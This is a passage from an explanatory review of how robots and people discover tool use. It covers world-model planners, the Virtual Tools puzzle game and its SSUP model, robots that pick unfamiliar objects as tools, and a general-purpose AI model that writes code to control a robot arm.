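Better guesses in the later rounds could not make up for this. Picking up a brush doesn't move the crumbs, so a plan that grips the brush and stops scores the same as a plan that does nothing, and the planner has no basis for keeping it and improving on it. In Forestier and colleagues' experiment, the robot that set goals only for the ball was stuck for the same reason, except that here the failed attempts are imagined.

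The invented probabilities for the stick and the ball show roughly how much demonstrations could help. If a random sequence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of touching, gripping and using the tool, then 100 sequences have about a 1% chance of including a successful one. If demonstrations raise the chance per sequence to 1 in 20, that 1% rises to over 99%. Without demonstrations, the planner would need about 46,000 sequences to reach 99%. Imagined attempts take little compute, so a faster computer might manage this, but a longer search would also find more sequences that succeed only because the world model is wrong.

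Demonstrations also improved the world model itself. When it was trained only on random data, its predictions were about twice as far off as the full method's. In her account of the work, Xie says that "undirected experimentation isn't enough" for interactions such as sweeping dirt into a dustpan. That is true of random experiments. But the comparison did not include a robot that practised with each object separately or looked for things it could influence, as the curious agents did, so it doesn't show that demonstrations are the only solution.

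The robot's tool use was therefore emergent in a different sense from that of Nguyen and Choe's arm, which had step-by-step rewards but no demonstrations. Xie and colleagues' robot was scored only on the target's position, so it got no credit for touching a tool, but it had 1,200 demonstrations of people using tools and a reflex that helped it grasp the tools.

The robot learned how a tool's motion affects its target by predicting images. The proposed actions don't depend on the goal, so the robot needed the world model to predict which sweep would take the crumbs to the marked place. Imitation alone, which lacked this prediction, usually failed to do anything useful with the tool. The evidence covers sweeping, wiping and hooking. Xie and colleagues point out that some tools, such as screwdrivers, also require force sensing, which a camera doesn't provide.

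### Larger world models

World models for robots have since become much larger, and several now train on video from the internet before learning anything about a robot. V-JEPA 2 (2025) predicts a compact description of the future instead of an image. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could plan simple manipulation after training on 62 hours of robot data. Goals have also become easier to set. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the clicks with a written instruction and picked the plan whose predicted outcome best matched it. This solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and scenes, while ten robot policies fine-tuned for comparison averaged 22%.

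The closest successor to the 2019 robot is probably the system in *PointWorld* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2026). A depth camera turns the scene into a cloud of 3D points. The program adds points on the gripper and calculates their future positions from the planned movement. A neural network then predicts how far every point in the scene will move over the next second. A person marks an object and where it should go. The planner tries 256 variations of a movement, averages them with more weight on those that score better, and repeats this 20 times.

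The network learned from about two million short recordings, roughly 500 hours in total. On real recordings it had not been trained on, its predictions for moving points were off by about 3 cm on average. Without further training or demonstrations, it let a real robot arm push boxes, fold a scarf, open a microwave and sweep with a duster and a broom.

The sweeping is tool use, and the planner worked out the movement without a demonstration of the task. However, the arm started each sweep with the tool already in its gripper. As in the example with the stick, this is a large head start. Huang and colleagues left out the problem of picking up the tool, which Xie and colleagues had needed demonstrations and a reflex to solve. All of the training recordings also came from people steering real or simulated robots by remote control.

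### Models that still expect success

Recent models are still too optimistic, as they were in 2019. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) took movements that should succeed and spoiled them in six ways, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They then had 12 configurations of current world models predict the result. Many of them tended to predict success anyway, and larger models were not reliably better at following the commanded movement. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, since collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes.

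Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to stop models from predicting success for movements that fail. One previously released model they tested rated about 79% of 484 failing movements as likely successes. They slightly altered successful demonstrations, carried out the altered movements to see what happened, and trained the model further on the results. They did this four times, starting from scratch each time, and the share fell to between 30% and 43%. On a real arm handling a cup, the share fell from 90% to 33%.

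The kind of failure used in training mattered more than the number. With equal numbers of failures, training on altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the model's average scores for successes and failures, while training on failures from a robot's own policy produced a gap of only 0.014. Each altered demonstration has a successful counterpart that starts from the same situation, so the network can learn what separates success from failure. However, in the run that reduced the share of misjudged failures to 30%, the model also wrongly expected 38% of successful movements to fail, compared with 31% for a model that had trained further without the altered movements.

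Robots can also collect failures by playing, as in the older experiments on curiosity. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), one AI model proposed small tasks with objects on a table, such as pushing something forward, and a second model controlled the arm to carry them out. The system could run for up to eight hours without a person. Yin and colleagues trained one world model on six hours of this play and another on six hours of human demonstrations. On successful grasps, the two world models' predicted images had almost equal errors, 0.082 and 0.084. On missed grasps, which demonstrators avoid, the error was 0.066 after play and 0.080 after demonstrations.

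*World Action Planner* (2026) reports that a world model trained on a limited amount of simulated data adapted to a real robot using only ten failed attempts. The model could then predict the successful placement of a can that it had never trained on.

### Tool use without tool demonstrations

All of these systems had some human help in learning to use tools. Yin and colleagues' world model, for example, was first trained on recordings of people steering robot arms, and the robot played with objects the researchers put on the table.

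Ye and colleagues come closest in one respect. Their model predicts a video of what should happen and the arm movements that go with it, so it doesn't have to search through possible plans. They trained it on about 500 hours of people steering a two-armed robot, then gave it ten tasks that were absent from those recordings, including ironing and painting with a brush. It completed 39.5% of the steps on average, while the best model without video prediction completed 16.3%. The robot didn't have to discover that the iron was the tool to use, because its instructions were to grasp the iron and move it across the shirt. The underlying video model had also trained on a huge amount of internet video, which probably shows plenty of people ironing.

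Most of the failures came from errors in the predicted video, which the arms then carried out accurately. In one case the robot was supposed to draw on a whiteboard, but the model predicted that it would pass the marker from one hand to the other, so the robot did that instead. Chen (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, likewise found that existing models of this kind often predict the wrong motion in unfamiliar settings.

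Demonstrations continued to help. Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the ten tasks, and progress on these rose from 38% to 54%, although with standard errors of 8 and 10 points the size of the gain is uncertain. AI can now generate demonstrations too. *Entangle* (2026) describes a robot that watched a generated video of hands pushing a pen holder forward and gathering three pens, and then did the same. This avoids recording a demonstration, but the generator must have learned from other videos what hands do with objects.

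A robot can also design its own experiments, as Brown and Sammut's simulated robot did. In *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with an ordinary physics engine and adds code for whatever the engine leaves out, such as wind or drying glue. It chooses experiments that should be informative and revises its code when a prediction fails. In five simulated settings it solved more tasks with fewer interactions than three other methods, and on a real robot it learned the force of the wind and the masses of dominoes. But the engine already contains the laws of motion and contact, so the agent can predict from the start that a moving stick will push a ball.

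## People and programs solving the same tool puzzles

People may have something like a rough physics engine in their heads, which could explain why they often find a use for an unfamiliar object within a few tries. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, three cognitive scientists at MIT, tested this idea with a computer game that both people and programs can play. They introduced the game in *The Tools Challenge* (2019). The final version of the work, *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2020), added more levels and players.

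### One tool, placed once

Each level of the Virtual Tools game shows a flat scene in which some objects are fixed and others can move. The goal is always to get a red object into a green area. The player picks one of three oddly shaped tools shown beside the scene and clicks where it should go. Gravity then switches on, and the player can only watch. After a failure, the player can reset the scene and try again.

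In a level called Catapult, the red ball rests on a plank. A heavy enough tool, dropped on the other end of the plank from the right height, can fling the ball into the goal. Some players saw this at once and only had to adjust the drop. Others started with a plan that could not work and then switched.

Twelve of the first 20 levels form pairs that look almost the same but need different solutions. Launch A has a ramp that makes the level fairly easy, and Launch B doesn't. One player of Launch B first used a tool as a bridge, perhaps expecting the ball to start rolling by itself. When it didn't, the player realised that something had to hit the ball, and after several more tries made a tool hook around a ledge and swing into the ball.

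Players place tools by clicking, so the game leaves out the coupling between hand and tool. It tests only whether they can predict what a tool will do to other objects.

### Sample, simulate, update

Allen and colleagues wrote a program that plays the game as they think people do. They call it SSUP, for "sample, simulate, update".

To sample a possible move, the program picks one of the movable objects at random and chooses a position near it. The probability of considering a given tool at position (x, y) is

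p(tool, x, y) = 1/3 × average over movable objects of p(x | object) · p(y | object)

The three tools are equally likely because players have never seen them. The horizontal position x falls within a strip slightly wider than the object. The vertical position y follows a bell curve centred on the object, so the tool may land above or below it. In Catapult, most candidates will therefore be near the ball or the plank.

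The program then simulates the move four times, using the same physics engine as the game but with random errors whenever objects collide:

φ′ ~ N(φ, σ_φ²) and e′ ~ N(e, σ_e²)

Here φ is the true direction of the collision force and e is the true bounciness. The program uses φ′ and e′ instead, which it draws from bell curves around the true values. It scores the move by

r = 1 − d_tool / d_none

where d_tool is the closest the red object gets to the goal, averaged over the four simulations, and d_none is the closest it would get if the player did nothing. Suppose the ball would get no closer than 40 pixels by itself, and in the four simulations it gets to within 0, 5, 10 and 25 pixels. The average is 10, so the score is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. A tool that changes nothing scores 0. If the score is above a threshold, the program makes the move in the real game. If five candidates in a row fall short,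 it makes the best move it has imagined so far and not yet tried.

To update its beliefs, the program keeps a bell curve of promising positions for each tool and a probability for choosing each tool. It adjusts all these numbers, θ, after every move a:

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the program currently gives to the move, ∇ is the direction of change in θ that would raise this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the adjustment. For the centre μ of a tool's bell curve, which has width σ, the rule becomes

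μ ← μ + α · r · (a − μ) / σ²

If the curve is centred on position 100, the program tries position 120, and α/σ² is 0.2, then a score of 0.75 shifts the centre to 103. A score of −0.5, from a move that left the ball further away than doing nothing would have, shifts it to 98.

The program learns from simulated moves as well as real ones. After each real attempt, it simulates using the other two tools in the same place, which helps it determine whether the tool or the position was wrong. In a run that Allen and colleagues describe, the program first made a move that could not work, then narrowly failed by dropping a heavy block on the right side of the scene. It solved the puzzle by dropping the block from higher up.

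### The scores

The researchers recruited 94 people online and gave each of them 14 of the 20 levels, with two minutes per level. They ran each program 250 times and allowed it ten attempts per level. They also ran versions of SSUP with one part removed to see what each part contributed.

| Player | Average attempts per level | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 | 81% |
| Full program | 4.2 | 77% |
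| Without updating | 5.4 | 69% |
| Without simulation | 5.2 | 59% |
| Without the object-based prior | 5.6 | 61% |
| Learns the objects' physical properties instead of good moves | 5.7 | 65% |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 34% |
| Random guessing | 8.9 | 32% |

Roughly the same levels were hard for the full program as for people, with a correlation of 0.86 between their solution rates. In a second experiment, Allen and colleagues tested 50 new people on ten new levels without changing any of the program's settings, and the correlation was 0.95. Removing the prior or the simulation hurt the program again, but removing the updating made no reliable difference.

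The deep reinforcement learner was a neural network that received images of the scene and the tools. It trained on 150,000 examples from 4,500 levels, which a program generated from five of the original ones. A network trained on variations of one level learned to solve that kind of level. The network trained on all five kinds seems to have learned to launch things but not to support them from below.

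### What the game supports

Allen and colleagues conclude that knowledge about objects and a mental simulator "must already be in place" for a player to solve such puzzles as quickly as people do. On this view, players discover a tool mostly by searching their own knowledge, with a few real attempts to correct it. The people's results fit this. They solved more levels towards the end (86% of the last three, compared with 76% of the first three), but they didn't need fewer attempts to do so. The program that learned about the objects' physical properties did no better than the one that learned nothing between attempts, apparently because there was little left to learn about how the game's world works.

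However, the game's design makes exploration less useful, because everything that matters is visible and all objects have much the same density, friction and bounciness. The researchers acknowledge that people would probably revise their beliefs about the physics if an object turned out to be unusually heavy or glued down.

The comparison with deep reinforcement learning is also lopsided. SSUP gets the positions of the objects and a slightly noisy copy of the game's own physics, while the network had to learn to see, predict and plan from images alone. The network had much more practice with the game than people did, but less experience overall. If each of its 150,000 examples lasted 20 seconds, it had 833 hours of experience, while a 30-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 175,000 hours.

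Similar scores also don't prove that people solve the puzzles by simulation. When Allen and colleagues compared where people and programs placed the tools, the deep reinforcement learner matched people worst, but they could not distinguish among the other programs. In a level where a container has to tip over, SSUP quickly found that a tool underneath would do it, while many people tried to tip it from above. In another level, Filler, which Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum describe on their website, *The Virtual Tools Game*, a block almost exactly fits a hole. People find the solution obvious, but SSUP solves the level only 10% of the time because it is unlikely to sample the precise position. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes an unresolved debate about how much people simulate. Some recent experiments suggest that they often rely on a quick and fairly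 inflexible link between what they see and what they do.

### Where the knowledge comes from

The prior and the simulator must come from either evolution or earlier learning. Allen and colleagues trace people's knowledge of how objects interact to infancy, and leave open how people form more specific expectations about tools. Their claim is about what happens once a player starts a puzzle, so it is compatible with years of slow learning beforehand, of the kind seen in infants with a rake. Whether the knowledge can be learned matters more for building machines. If it can, designers need not write it in by hand, as Allen and colleagues did for SSUP.

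The game has also provided some evidence on whether experience matters. *Lifelong learning of cognitive styles for physical problem-solving* compared 60 children and adults born with limb differences to 85 born with two hands. The groups were equally good at the game, but those with limb differences thought longer before acting and needed fewer attempts. Since all the players used the same simple controls, the difference probably comes from their lives outside the game. But the difference is in how they search for a solution, so we can infer little from it about how they learned that a falling block pushes things down.

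There is better evidence that a machine can acquire useful priors from general data. *VLMgineer* (2025) used vision-language models, which train on text and images from the web, to design robot tools and the movements for using them. In tests, the designs beat ordinary human-made tools by 24.3% on average. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared systems on video games rather than physics puzzles. It reports that the best language model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% of levels without hand-coded knowledge, about the same as the 64% solved by EMPA, a program designed to build a theory of each game as it plays. A deep reinforcement learner solved 28%.

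### Strategies that carry over

The original levels were so varied that a trick from one was rarely useful in the next. In *Abstract strategy learning underlies flexible transfer in physical problem solving*, Allen, Smith and colleagues (2020) therefore had 153 people each practise on ten levels of a single type, with three attempts per level. Everyone then played the same six test levels. Practice with tipping levels raised the success rate on a new tipping level from 61% to 94%, and practice with propping up a table raised the success rate on a new level of that type from 61% to 90%. Practice did not measurably improve success on two unrelated levels, so people seem to have learned strategies rather than a better general model of the game.

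A learned strategy can also get in the way. People who had practised catapulting kept trying to catapult the ball in a test level where hitting it directly was easier, and they did no better than the others.

Another 62 people took tests that looked different from the practice levels but relied on the same physical idea. After catapult practice, 76% solved a new kind of catapult level, compared with 32% of people who had practised something else. For tables, the figures were 100% and 63%. Tipping practice did not help overall, because more than half of the people had learned to tip the container from above, while the new level required a tool underneath. None of these people solved it, compared with 70% of those who had learned to tip from below.

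In a third experiment, with 168 people, players watched videos showing that objects of one colour were heavy and those of another were light. Some then adjusted their first move to the weight of a ball they had never handled. In the level type where the effect was clearest, they hit heavy balls harder. This is hard to explain as a habit, since a habit would change only after practice with the new ball. But the experiments were exploratory, and each person practised only one strategy, so they don't show that people can learn several at once, which the neural network failed to do.

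SSUP cannot chain strategies or work backwards from a goal. In a level where the player should first launch a ball over a barrier, it succeeded only 8% of the time, because knocking a different ball closer to the goal earned a better score. *Flexible Physical Problem Solving with Strategy Acquisition and Composition* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that people chain strategies in both directions in an extended version of the game. The paper proposed a program that plans a sequence of physical events and uses simulation to fill in the details.

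### AI models on physical puzzles

In 2019, Allen and colleagues proposed that AI systems should learn physics elsewhere and encounter the game only as a test, as people do. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) noted that nobody had yet proposed a machine learning solution to the game. Pretrained models can now attempt the game's puzzles as Allen and colleagues proposed, and researchers have tried them on several similar puzzles.

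*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, August 2025) tested 17 vision-language models. One set of puzzles, PHYRE, closely resembles Virtual Tools. The player places a ball in a scene so that two other objects touch. To make the task easier, the researchers limited the models to 25 positions and five sizes, or 125 possible moves. Even the most advanced models generally solved less than 4% of the puzzles at the first attempt, and the best reached 23.1% after ten. The models learned little from their failures, whereas SSUP has an update step for doing so. In the game *Angry Birds*, the best model cleared 41% of levels, compared with 65% for a human player and 18% for random moves. In *Cut the Rope*, the best model scored 26%, compared with 41% for a human player and 11% for random moves.

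Asking the models to predict the result before acting, which resembles SSUP's simulation step, helped only on simpler tasks and often hurt performance on harder ones. The models sometimes predicted correctly how a robot arm should move, but then chose motor commands that didn't produce the movement. High scores could also be misleading. GPT-4o-mini won every game of simulated billiards by repeating a hard, direct shot that happened to work from the starting position, which was the same in each game.

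These models are now more than a year old, and the next test also used small or ageing ones. In *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability*, Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, play a 1990s puzzle game in which players build chain reactions out of balls, ramps and animals. None solved a complete puzzle. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash understood the game best, but they rounded positions to the nearest ten, so they often missed their targets. The researchers call their negative answer definitive, but they tested none of the strongest models, so their results cannot settle the question.

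Newer models still show part of this gap. *ToolDex* (November 2026) reported that current models are good at naming a tool that would do a job, but that Gemini and Qwen models often failed to mark exactly where it was in the picture. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested learned simulators and found that 13 video world models still made mistakes about what contact causes and what holds objects up.

The strongest models now seem to struggle more with exploring than with acting. *RoboQuest* (October 2026) tested six frontier models on physical tasks that required searching, inspecting and testing things. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 23.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 23.2%. The models carried out individual skills correctly 72 to 81% of the time, and poor execution explained only about a fifth of the failures. More often, they stopped before inspecting the whole scene, decided without the evidence they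 needed, or did something they could not undo.

One task was a puzzle box with locks. When the researchers covered the locks, so that a model had to learn how the box worked by trial and error, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 37%, while GPT-6 Astra did as well as before. Virtual Tools could not have revealed this difference, because its players can see every part of the puzzle before they move.

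## Robots that pick unfamiliar objects as tools without practising with them

People who solve a tool puzzle in a few tries rely on what they already know about objects. A robot could start with just what it can already do with its hand. If it knows how to pull a disk closer but the disk is too far away, the robot needs only extra reach, which a hooked stick would provide.

In *Towards Emergence of Tool Use in Robots*, Tee, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a program that let a robot with no earlier experience of tools recognise an object it had never seen before as a tool, and use it for a task it could not otherwise do. Ganesh, one of the researchers, explains the reasoning in *Teaching Robots to Improvise (Using Tools)*, which he published under the name Gowrishankar. He writes that roboticists had treated tool use as a problem of exploration, in which a robot either tries things out,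 as Stoytchev's arm did with its sticks, or copies somebody. He thinks a robot can skip both if the tool does what a hand does.

### Using a stick as a hand

The method has four steps:

1. The program checks whether the robot can do the task with its bare hand.
2. If the target is out of reach, the program searches the scene for an object shaped like the hand in the pose that the task requires.
3. It works out where to grip the object so that the matching part can take the place of the hand.
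4. The robot makes its usual hand movement, but with that part.

The last step needs no new skill because, to the arm, a firmly held tool is just a longer final segment. If h is the position of the hand, R its orientation and t the fixed offset from the hand to the useful part of the tool, that part is at

p = h + R · t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's arm can reach 60 cm and a disk lies 75 cm away. To pull the disk 30 cm closer by hand, the robot would have to move its hand from 75 cm to 45 cm, but 75 cm is out of reach. With a hook that extends 25 cm beyond its grip, it can pull the disk the same distance by moving its hand from 50 cm to 20 cm. The program only has to allow for the tool's length when the wrist turns, since a 10-degree turn swings the hook by about 4 cm.

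In the 2018 experiment, the robot had to move a disk to a marked point on a table without grasping it, by pulling it, pushing it or shifting it sideways. The robot recognised when it needed a tool, found one and completed the task, according to *Recognizing the right tool for the job* (2019), an article from A*STAR, the Singapore research agency that employed Tee.

Tee, Cheong, Li and Ganesh published a fuller version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and tested it on a robot called Olivia. A*STAR's *Robot Olivia’s lessons in tool mastery* (2023) describes how Olivia first explored what its own limb could do, such as lifting, pinching and pushing, then used the relevant features of the limb as a visual template for finding tools. A frying pan, for example, could serve as a hammer for driving in a nail. This version also planned the grip and a path around obstacles. Gowrishankar describes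 a robot that could not reach a bucket because of obstacles, so it found a cleaning stick and used it to pick up the bucket.

None of these three accounts gives a success rate or the number of objects the robot tried, so they are evidence that the method can work but not of how often it does. They are still impressive in one respect, because the robot chose its tool for a reason before touching one.

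The researchers gave the robot its skill with the bare hand and the rule that a similar shape will do a similar job. In 2018 they also wrote the hand-shape templates themselves, and Tee named learning them automatically as the next step. Nobody rewarded the robot for using tools or showed it how to use one, but the four steps are a program for using tools. The robot found for itself only which object would do in a particular scene and where to hold it.

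In *Learning at the Ends* (Saponaro, Vicente and colleagues, 2018), a humanoid robot gained its knowledge about hands from experience instead of a template. It explored with its own hand and used what it learned to choose tools, without practising with the tools themselves.

### Does the brain treat a tool as a hand?

Tee and colleagues took their idea from research on embodiment, the theory that the brain treats a tool as part of the body. The review *Tool-use* traces this research to recordings that Iriki and colleagues made from the brains of monkeys. Another review, *Body Schema plasticity of the arm*, describes an experiment in which people pointed to the midpoint of their arm. They placed it closer to the hand after training with a tool than before, as if the arm had grown.

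Such changes follow practice, so they can't by themselves explain how someone uses an object well on the first try. In *The role of functionality in the body model for self-attribution*, Aymerich-Franch and Ganesh (2016) proposed an explanation that needs less practice, in which the brain may accept an object as a limb partly because the object allows the actions the brain associates with that limb. Function would then matter more than appearance, and a hammer could serve as a fist straight away.

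Weser and Proffitt (2019), in *Tool Embodiment*, found some support for this using the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. In their version, the person and the rubber hand each held a tool. The place where people felt their own hand to be drifted only if the tool's action matched the hand's, as when a precise grip produces a precise grasp.

Other evidence suggests that long use does not turn a tool into a kind of hand in the brain. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations*, scanned the brains of seven people who regularly used a litter picker and 12 novices while they watched videos of hands and tools grasping things. Brain activity for the litter picker resembled activity for hands less in the experts than in the novices. The experiment was small and people only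 watched, but five of the seven experts showed the effect individually. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue more generally that a change in the brain's map of the body does not show that a brain area has taken on a new function.

Schone and colleagues found that brain activity for a tool was more like that for a hand in novices than in experienced users. This is a problem for the claim that practice merges tool and hand. It is less of a problem for a robot that uses its hand only as a first guess about an unfamiliar object, since the robot is also a novice with that object. The robot's method would work equally well if the theory of the brain behind it were wrong.

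### Tools that do what no hand does

Gowrishankar divides tools into three categories, and the method covers only one of them.

| Category | Examples | Relation to the bare hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hammer, pliers | Same task, same movement |
| 2 | Car jack | Same task, different movement |
| 3 | Vacuum cleaner, chainsaw | A task the hand cannot do |

A robot with a template for lifting would not choose a jack to raise a car, because a jack does not look like a hand lifting a car and pumping it is not a lifting movement. Gowrishankar says that people can't use such tools intuitively either, and have to read instructions, copy someone or explore.

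This seems too strict. Some players of the Virtual Tools game saw at once how to use a plank as a catapult. One could reply that a fist could also strike the plank, but almost anything counts as an extension of the hand if the action is described loosely enough. He also says that the tools animals use all fit Category 1, but the chimpanzee that climbs on boxes to reach fruit is hard to fit in, because no hand does what a box does. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) mentions another awkward case, crows that drop stones into water to raise its level. These crows use an object unlike a beak in a way unlike reaching for food.

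The method also has a limit within Category 1. Cheong, one of the researchers behind Olivia, points out that it depends on 3D vision and can't tell, for instance, that a hammer is heavy. A hammer that matches the template perfectly may still be too heavy for the arm to lift.

### Testing which features matter

Akbulut and colleagues start from a tool instead of a hand. Their robot arm can already pull a toy puck closer with a toy hockey stick. When the stick is no longer available, the robot has to choose a replacement from the objects around it, and the choice depends on which of the stick's features made the pull succeed. The program identifies these features by answering counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if the stick had been different.

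The program first gives GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, a picture of the task and a description of how the robot does it. The model lists features of the stick that might determine whether the robot succeeds. The program repeats this ten times and keeps the six features listed most often, in this case the shaft's length and thickness and the blade's angle, length, width and thickness.

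An editing program then produces 3D models of sticks that each differ from the original in only one feature, such as a shorter shaft. A copy of the robot tries the same pull with each of them in a physics simulator. If changing a feature changes the outcome, the feature matters, and the program records the range of values that work. The program changes one feature at a time because a robot that had only seen long wooden sticks succeed and short metal ones fail could not tell whether length or material was responsible.

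Features can also depend on each other, so the program next tries combinations of those that matter. Discarding the others first leaves fewer combinations to try. With three values per feature, seven features would give 2,187 combinations, while five would give 243. Akbulut and colleagues used 120 generated tools, while three earlier projects that trained neural networks on generated tools used between 600 and 18,000.

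For pulling, the shaft's length and thickness, the blade's angle and length, and the tool's mass made a clear difference, but the blade's width and thickness did not. GPT-5.2 left out mass at first and added it only when the program prompted it for more features.

To judge a new object, such as a selfie stick, the program takes a single image with depth information and reshapes the model of the hockey stick to fit it. It adjusts one feature at a time, starting with length and then angle, and goes through all the features twice. It measures the fit by the Chamfer distance, calculating the average distance from the points on each shape to the nearest point on the other and then averaging the two results. The program then checks whether the best-fitting values lie within the ranges that worked in simulation.

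The robot also uses the reshaped model to find where to hold the new object and which part to put behind the puck, since both points move with the shape. It learns an object's mass only by lifting it, and stops if the object is too heavy.

### Sticks, scoops and boxes to stand on

Akbulut and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and 24 objects:

- **Pulling:** The arm had to bring the puck within reach. The choices were two crowbars, a selfie stick, a walking cane, a shepherd's cane, a yoga stick and a curtain rod.
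- **Scooping:** The arm could already lift sweets out of a bowl with a wooden spoon. The nine possible replacements included a plastic cup, a metal spoon, a spatula and a toy shoe.
- **Reaching:** A four-legged Spot robot with an arm had to get something from a high shelf by stepping on an object that fitted between two obstacles. It could choose from eight, including milk crates, a stool and a small table.

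The researchers tested every object with the real robots to see which worked. If a task had two suitable objects, each method picked its top two and scored 50% if only one was suitable. The scores therefore measure tool choice, not how often the robot completed the task.

| Task | Akbulut and colleagues | GPT-5.2 alone | Best of three other methods | Simulation with 3D models of all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
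| Pulling | 90% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Scooping | 40% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Reaching | 67% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

The three other methods pick tools by visual similarity, by the shape of the contact area or by general knowledge of what objects are for. Only the last could be applied to reaching, where it did as well as the new method.

GPT-5.2's scores of zero are worse than chance, since a random ranking would sometimes be right. Giving the model the objects' dimensions did not help. It had to guess from pictures, whereas the new method could test objects in a simulator, and the objects that looked most plausible were often ones the robot couldn't use, such as heavy crowbars. Models of this kind can still help robots choose tools. In *GROW2* (Deng, Liu and Hsu, 2026), one named the object and the part to use, other programs located that part in 3D, and a simulated arm completed 87% of 100 tasks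 such as pounding and cutting.

The scooping scores show how much the method depends on its simulator. Even with an accurate 3D model of every object, simulation found only half of the suitable tools. The objects it misjudged included the toy shoe, which is soft, and the metal spoon, whose weight is unevenly distributed. The matching step also had trouble with the hollow table, because the program tried to fit a solid box to it. For hollow objects, the researchers had an AI model compare the object with the smallest and largest boxes that had worked.

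They also asked 22 people which features mattered. The program's features overlapped with the people's by 83% for pulling, 86% for scooping and 66% for reaching. People sometimes chose several names for nearly the same property. They also chose friction, which the method cannot yet handle because the robot would have to touch an object to estimate it.

### An explanation of a tool that already works

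Akbulut and colleagues' robot comes closer than Olivia to knowing why a tool works. It can reject a stick because the shaft is too short, and it has tested that a short shaft makes the pull fail. Brown and Sammut's simulated robot also ran experiments to find out what its tool needed, but the researchers had written the concepts for describing a tool in advance. In Akbulut and colleagues' method, an AI model suggests them. That makes the method easier to apply to a new task, but the program cannot discover a feature that the model never suggests. The model missed about 4% of the features that mattered, and 14% of its suggestions were changes that the editing program couldn't make.

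The robot also needs to start with a tool that works. It can discover that a cup will replace a spoon, but not that scooping gets sweets out of a bowl. The box task left even less to discover, because Spot's built-in controller does the climbing and, in simulation, the researchers placed the robot directly on top of the box. Unlike the chimpanzee, the robot didn't have to think of using a box, only work out which one to use.

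Both methods choose objects mainly by shape, so they would probably pick a stick that has the right shape but bends on contact. After a failure, Akbulut and colleagues' program requests more features and runs its simulations again, or moves on to the next object. It does not use the failed attempt to correct its simulator, whereas Stoytchev's arm adjusted its records after every failure.

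## A generalist AI model that picks up tools unprompted

Akbulut and colleagues' robot started with a working tool, and a general-purpose AI model only helped it choose a replacement. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple, November 2026) describes a robot arm that such a model controls from start to finish. The model received no robot demonstrations and no training for the tasks. In one episode, the arm couldn't reach a bottle, and the model used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards the robot, although the instruction did not mention the spoon.

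### A model that writes code for the arm

The AI model writes a short Python program, runs it, looks at the result and writes the next one, until it considers the task done. The programs can fetch camera images and depth measurements, read the position of the gripper and move the arm. The researchers call this an agentic manipulation policy.

The software between the model and the robot divides the scene into objects, gives the size and position of each, and can check whether the arm can reach a certain point. To move the arm, the model writes a program that lists gripper positions with arrival times and commands to open or close. The software converts these into joint angles and rejects movements that are too fast or out of reach. But it has no ready-made routine for grasping, pushing or placing, so the model has to work these out in every episode.

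In a simulated episode that Bagherieh and colleagues describe, the model put a banana in a bowl using eight programs. It planned to grip the banana across its width and chose a point on the fruit itself, because the centre of a curved object can lie outside it. A preview showed that the gripper would touch the table, so the model raised the grip slightly. After the lift, the reading for the gripper's opening had changed, which the model took as a sign that the banana had slipped or turned. It measured the bowl's position again and allowed for the banana hanging lower than planned.

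For the tests on real hardware, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 and three identical robot arms. They compared Claude with two policies trained on robot data. π0.5 turns images and an instruction directly into movements, and FLUX 3 Action is a world-action model, the type Ye and colleagues used to predict video and movements together. Each had nine trials at each of twelve tasks.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | FLUX 3 Action | π0.5 |
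|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in all 108 trials | 104 | 49 | 30 |
| Cube and banana into a bowl | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| All lemons and the orange onto a plate | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Average time for a successful trial | 280 seconds | 44 seconds | 62 seconds |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained policies. When a collision triggered the arm's safety stop, the AI model could reset the arm and continue, but for the other two the trial ended. Without the ability to reset, the model succeeded in 94 trials, still nearly twice as many as FLUX 3 Action.

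The model was also much slower. In an average successful trial, the arm moved for 69 seconds and waited for 211. The model can't change a movement once it has started, so the method suits scenes where nothing else moves.

In simulation, Bagherieh and colleagues tested 13 AI models on 120 tasks, with and without extra routines for picking up and putting down objects. The routines raised the success rates of the six weakest models by up to 17.6 percentage points but lowered those of the four strongest by up to 7.5. According to the researchers, this is because a routine retries a failed grasp by itself and then reports only whether it succeeded, so the model gets no information about what went wrong. Supplying more knowledge helped the agents in most of the earlier cases, but here it hindered the most capable ones.

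### A bottle just out of reach

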